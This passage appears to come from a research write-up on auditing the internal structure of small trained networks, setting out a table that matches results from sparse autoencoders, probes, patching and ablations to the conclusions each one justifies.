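The final check should repeat the same steps on the retrained L4 networks and their L2 versions, because tools that work on hand-built networks may fail on trained ones. A task involving language or planning would need its own detection rates, measured on the dense student or the Sokoban agent.

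The auditor should fix the interpretation of the results in advance too. Where the tools disagree, interventions on the network should usually outweigh descriptions of its activations:

| Result | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| All tests are clean, and the audit detects at least 90% of planted cases | The diagram is probably accurate, down to the smallest amount of hidden computation the audit reliably detects and for the kinds tested |
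| All tests are clean, but the audit misses many planted cases | No conclusion about the network; the audit is too weak |
| Deleting thin weights changes the outputs | The diagram is incomplete at this threshold and needs redrawing before further tests |
| The SAE finds more features than live neurons, and patching and errors on combined inputs agree | The network probably computes in superposition, and the labels on its neurons need revising |
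| The SAE finds extra features, but a partly frozen SAE does too and patching has no effect | The extra features are probably an artefact of the SAE |
| The SAE finds one feature per neuron, but removing a neuron damages outputs that the diagram assigns elsewhere | The computation is distributed or a connection is missing; the SAE result does not override the ablation |
| A probe finds a feature outside its module, but patching there has no effect | The information is present but probably unused, so the diagram can stand |
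| A probe fails, but patching the same neurons changes the output as predicted | The network uses the information in a form the probe cannot read |
| BIMT and plain L1 networks give the same results at equal loss | Sparsity is enough to explain the result, with no sign that distance matters |
| Training runs disagree | The conclusion applies to individual networks, and the auditor should report how many show each pattern |
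| In an agent, edits to decoded future moves change its behaviour, but no competing plans appear | The agent has a learned plan; search remains unproven |
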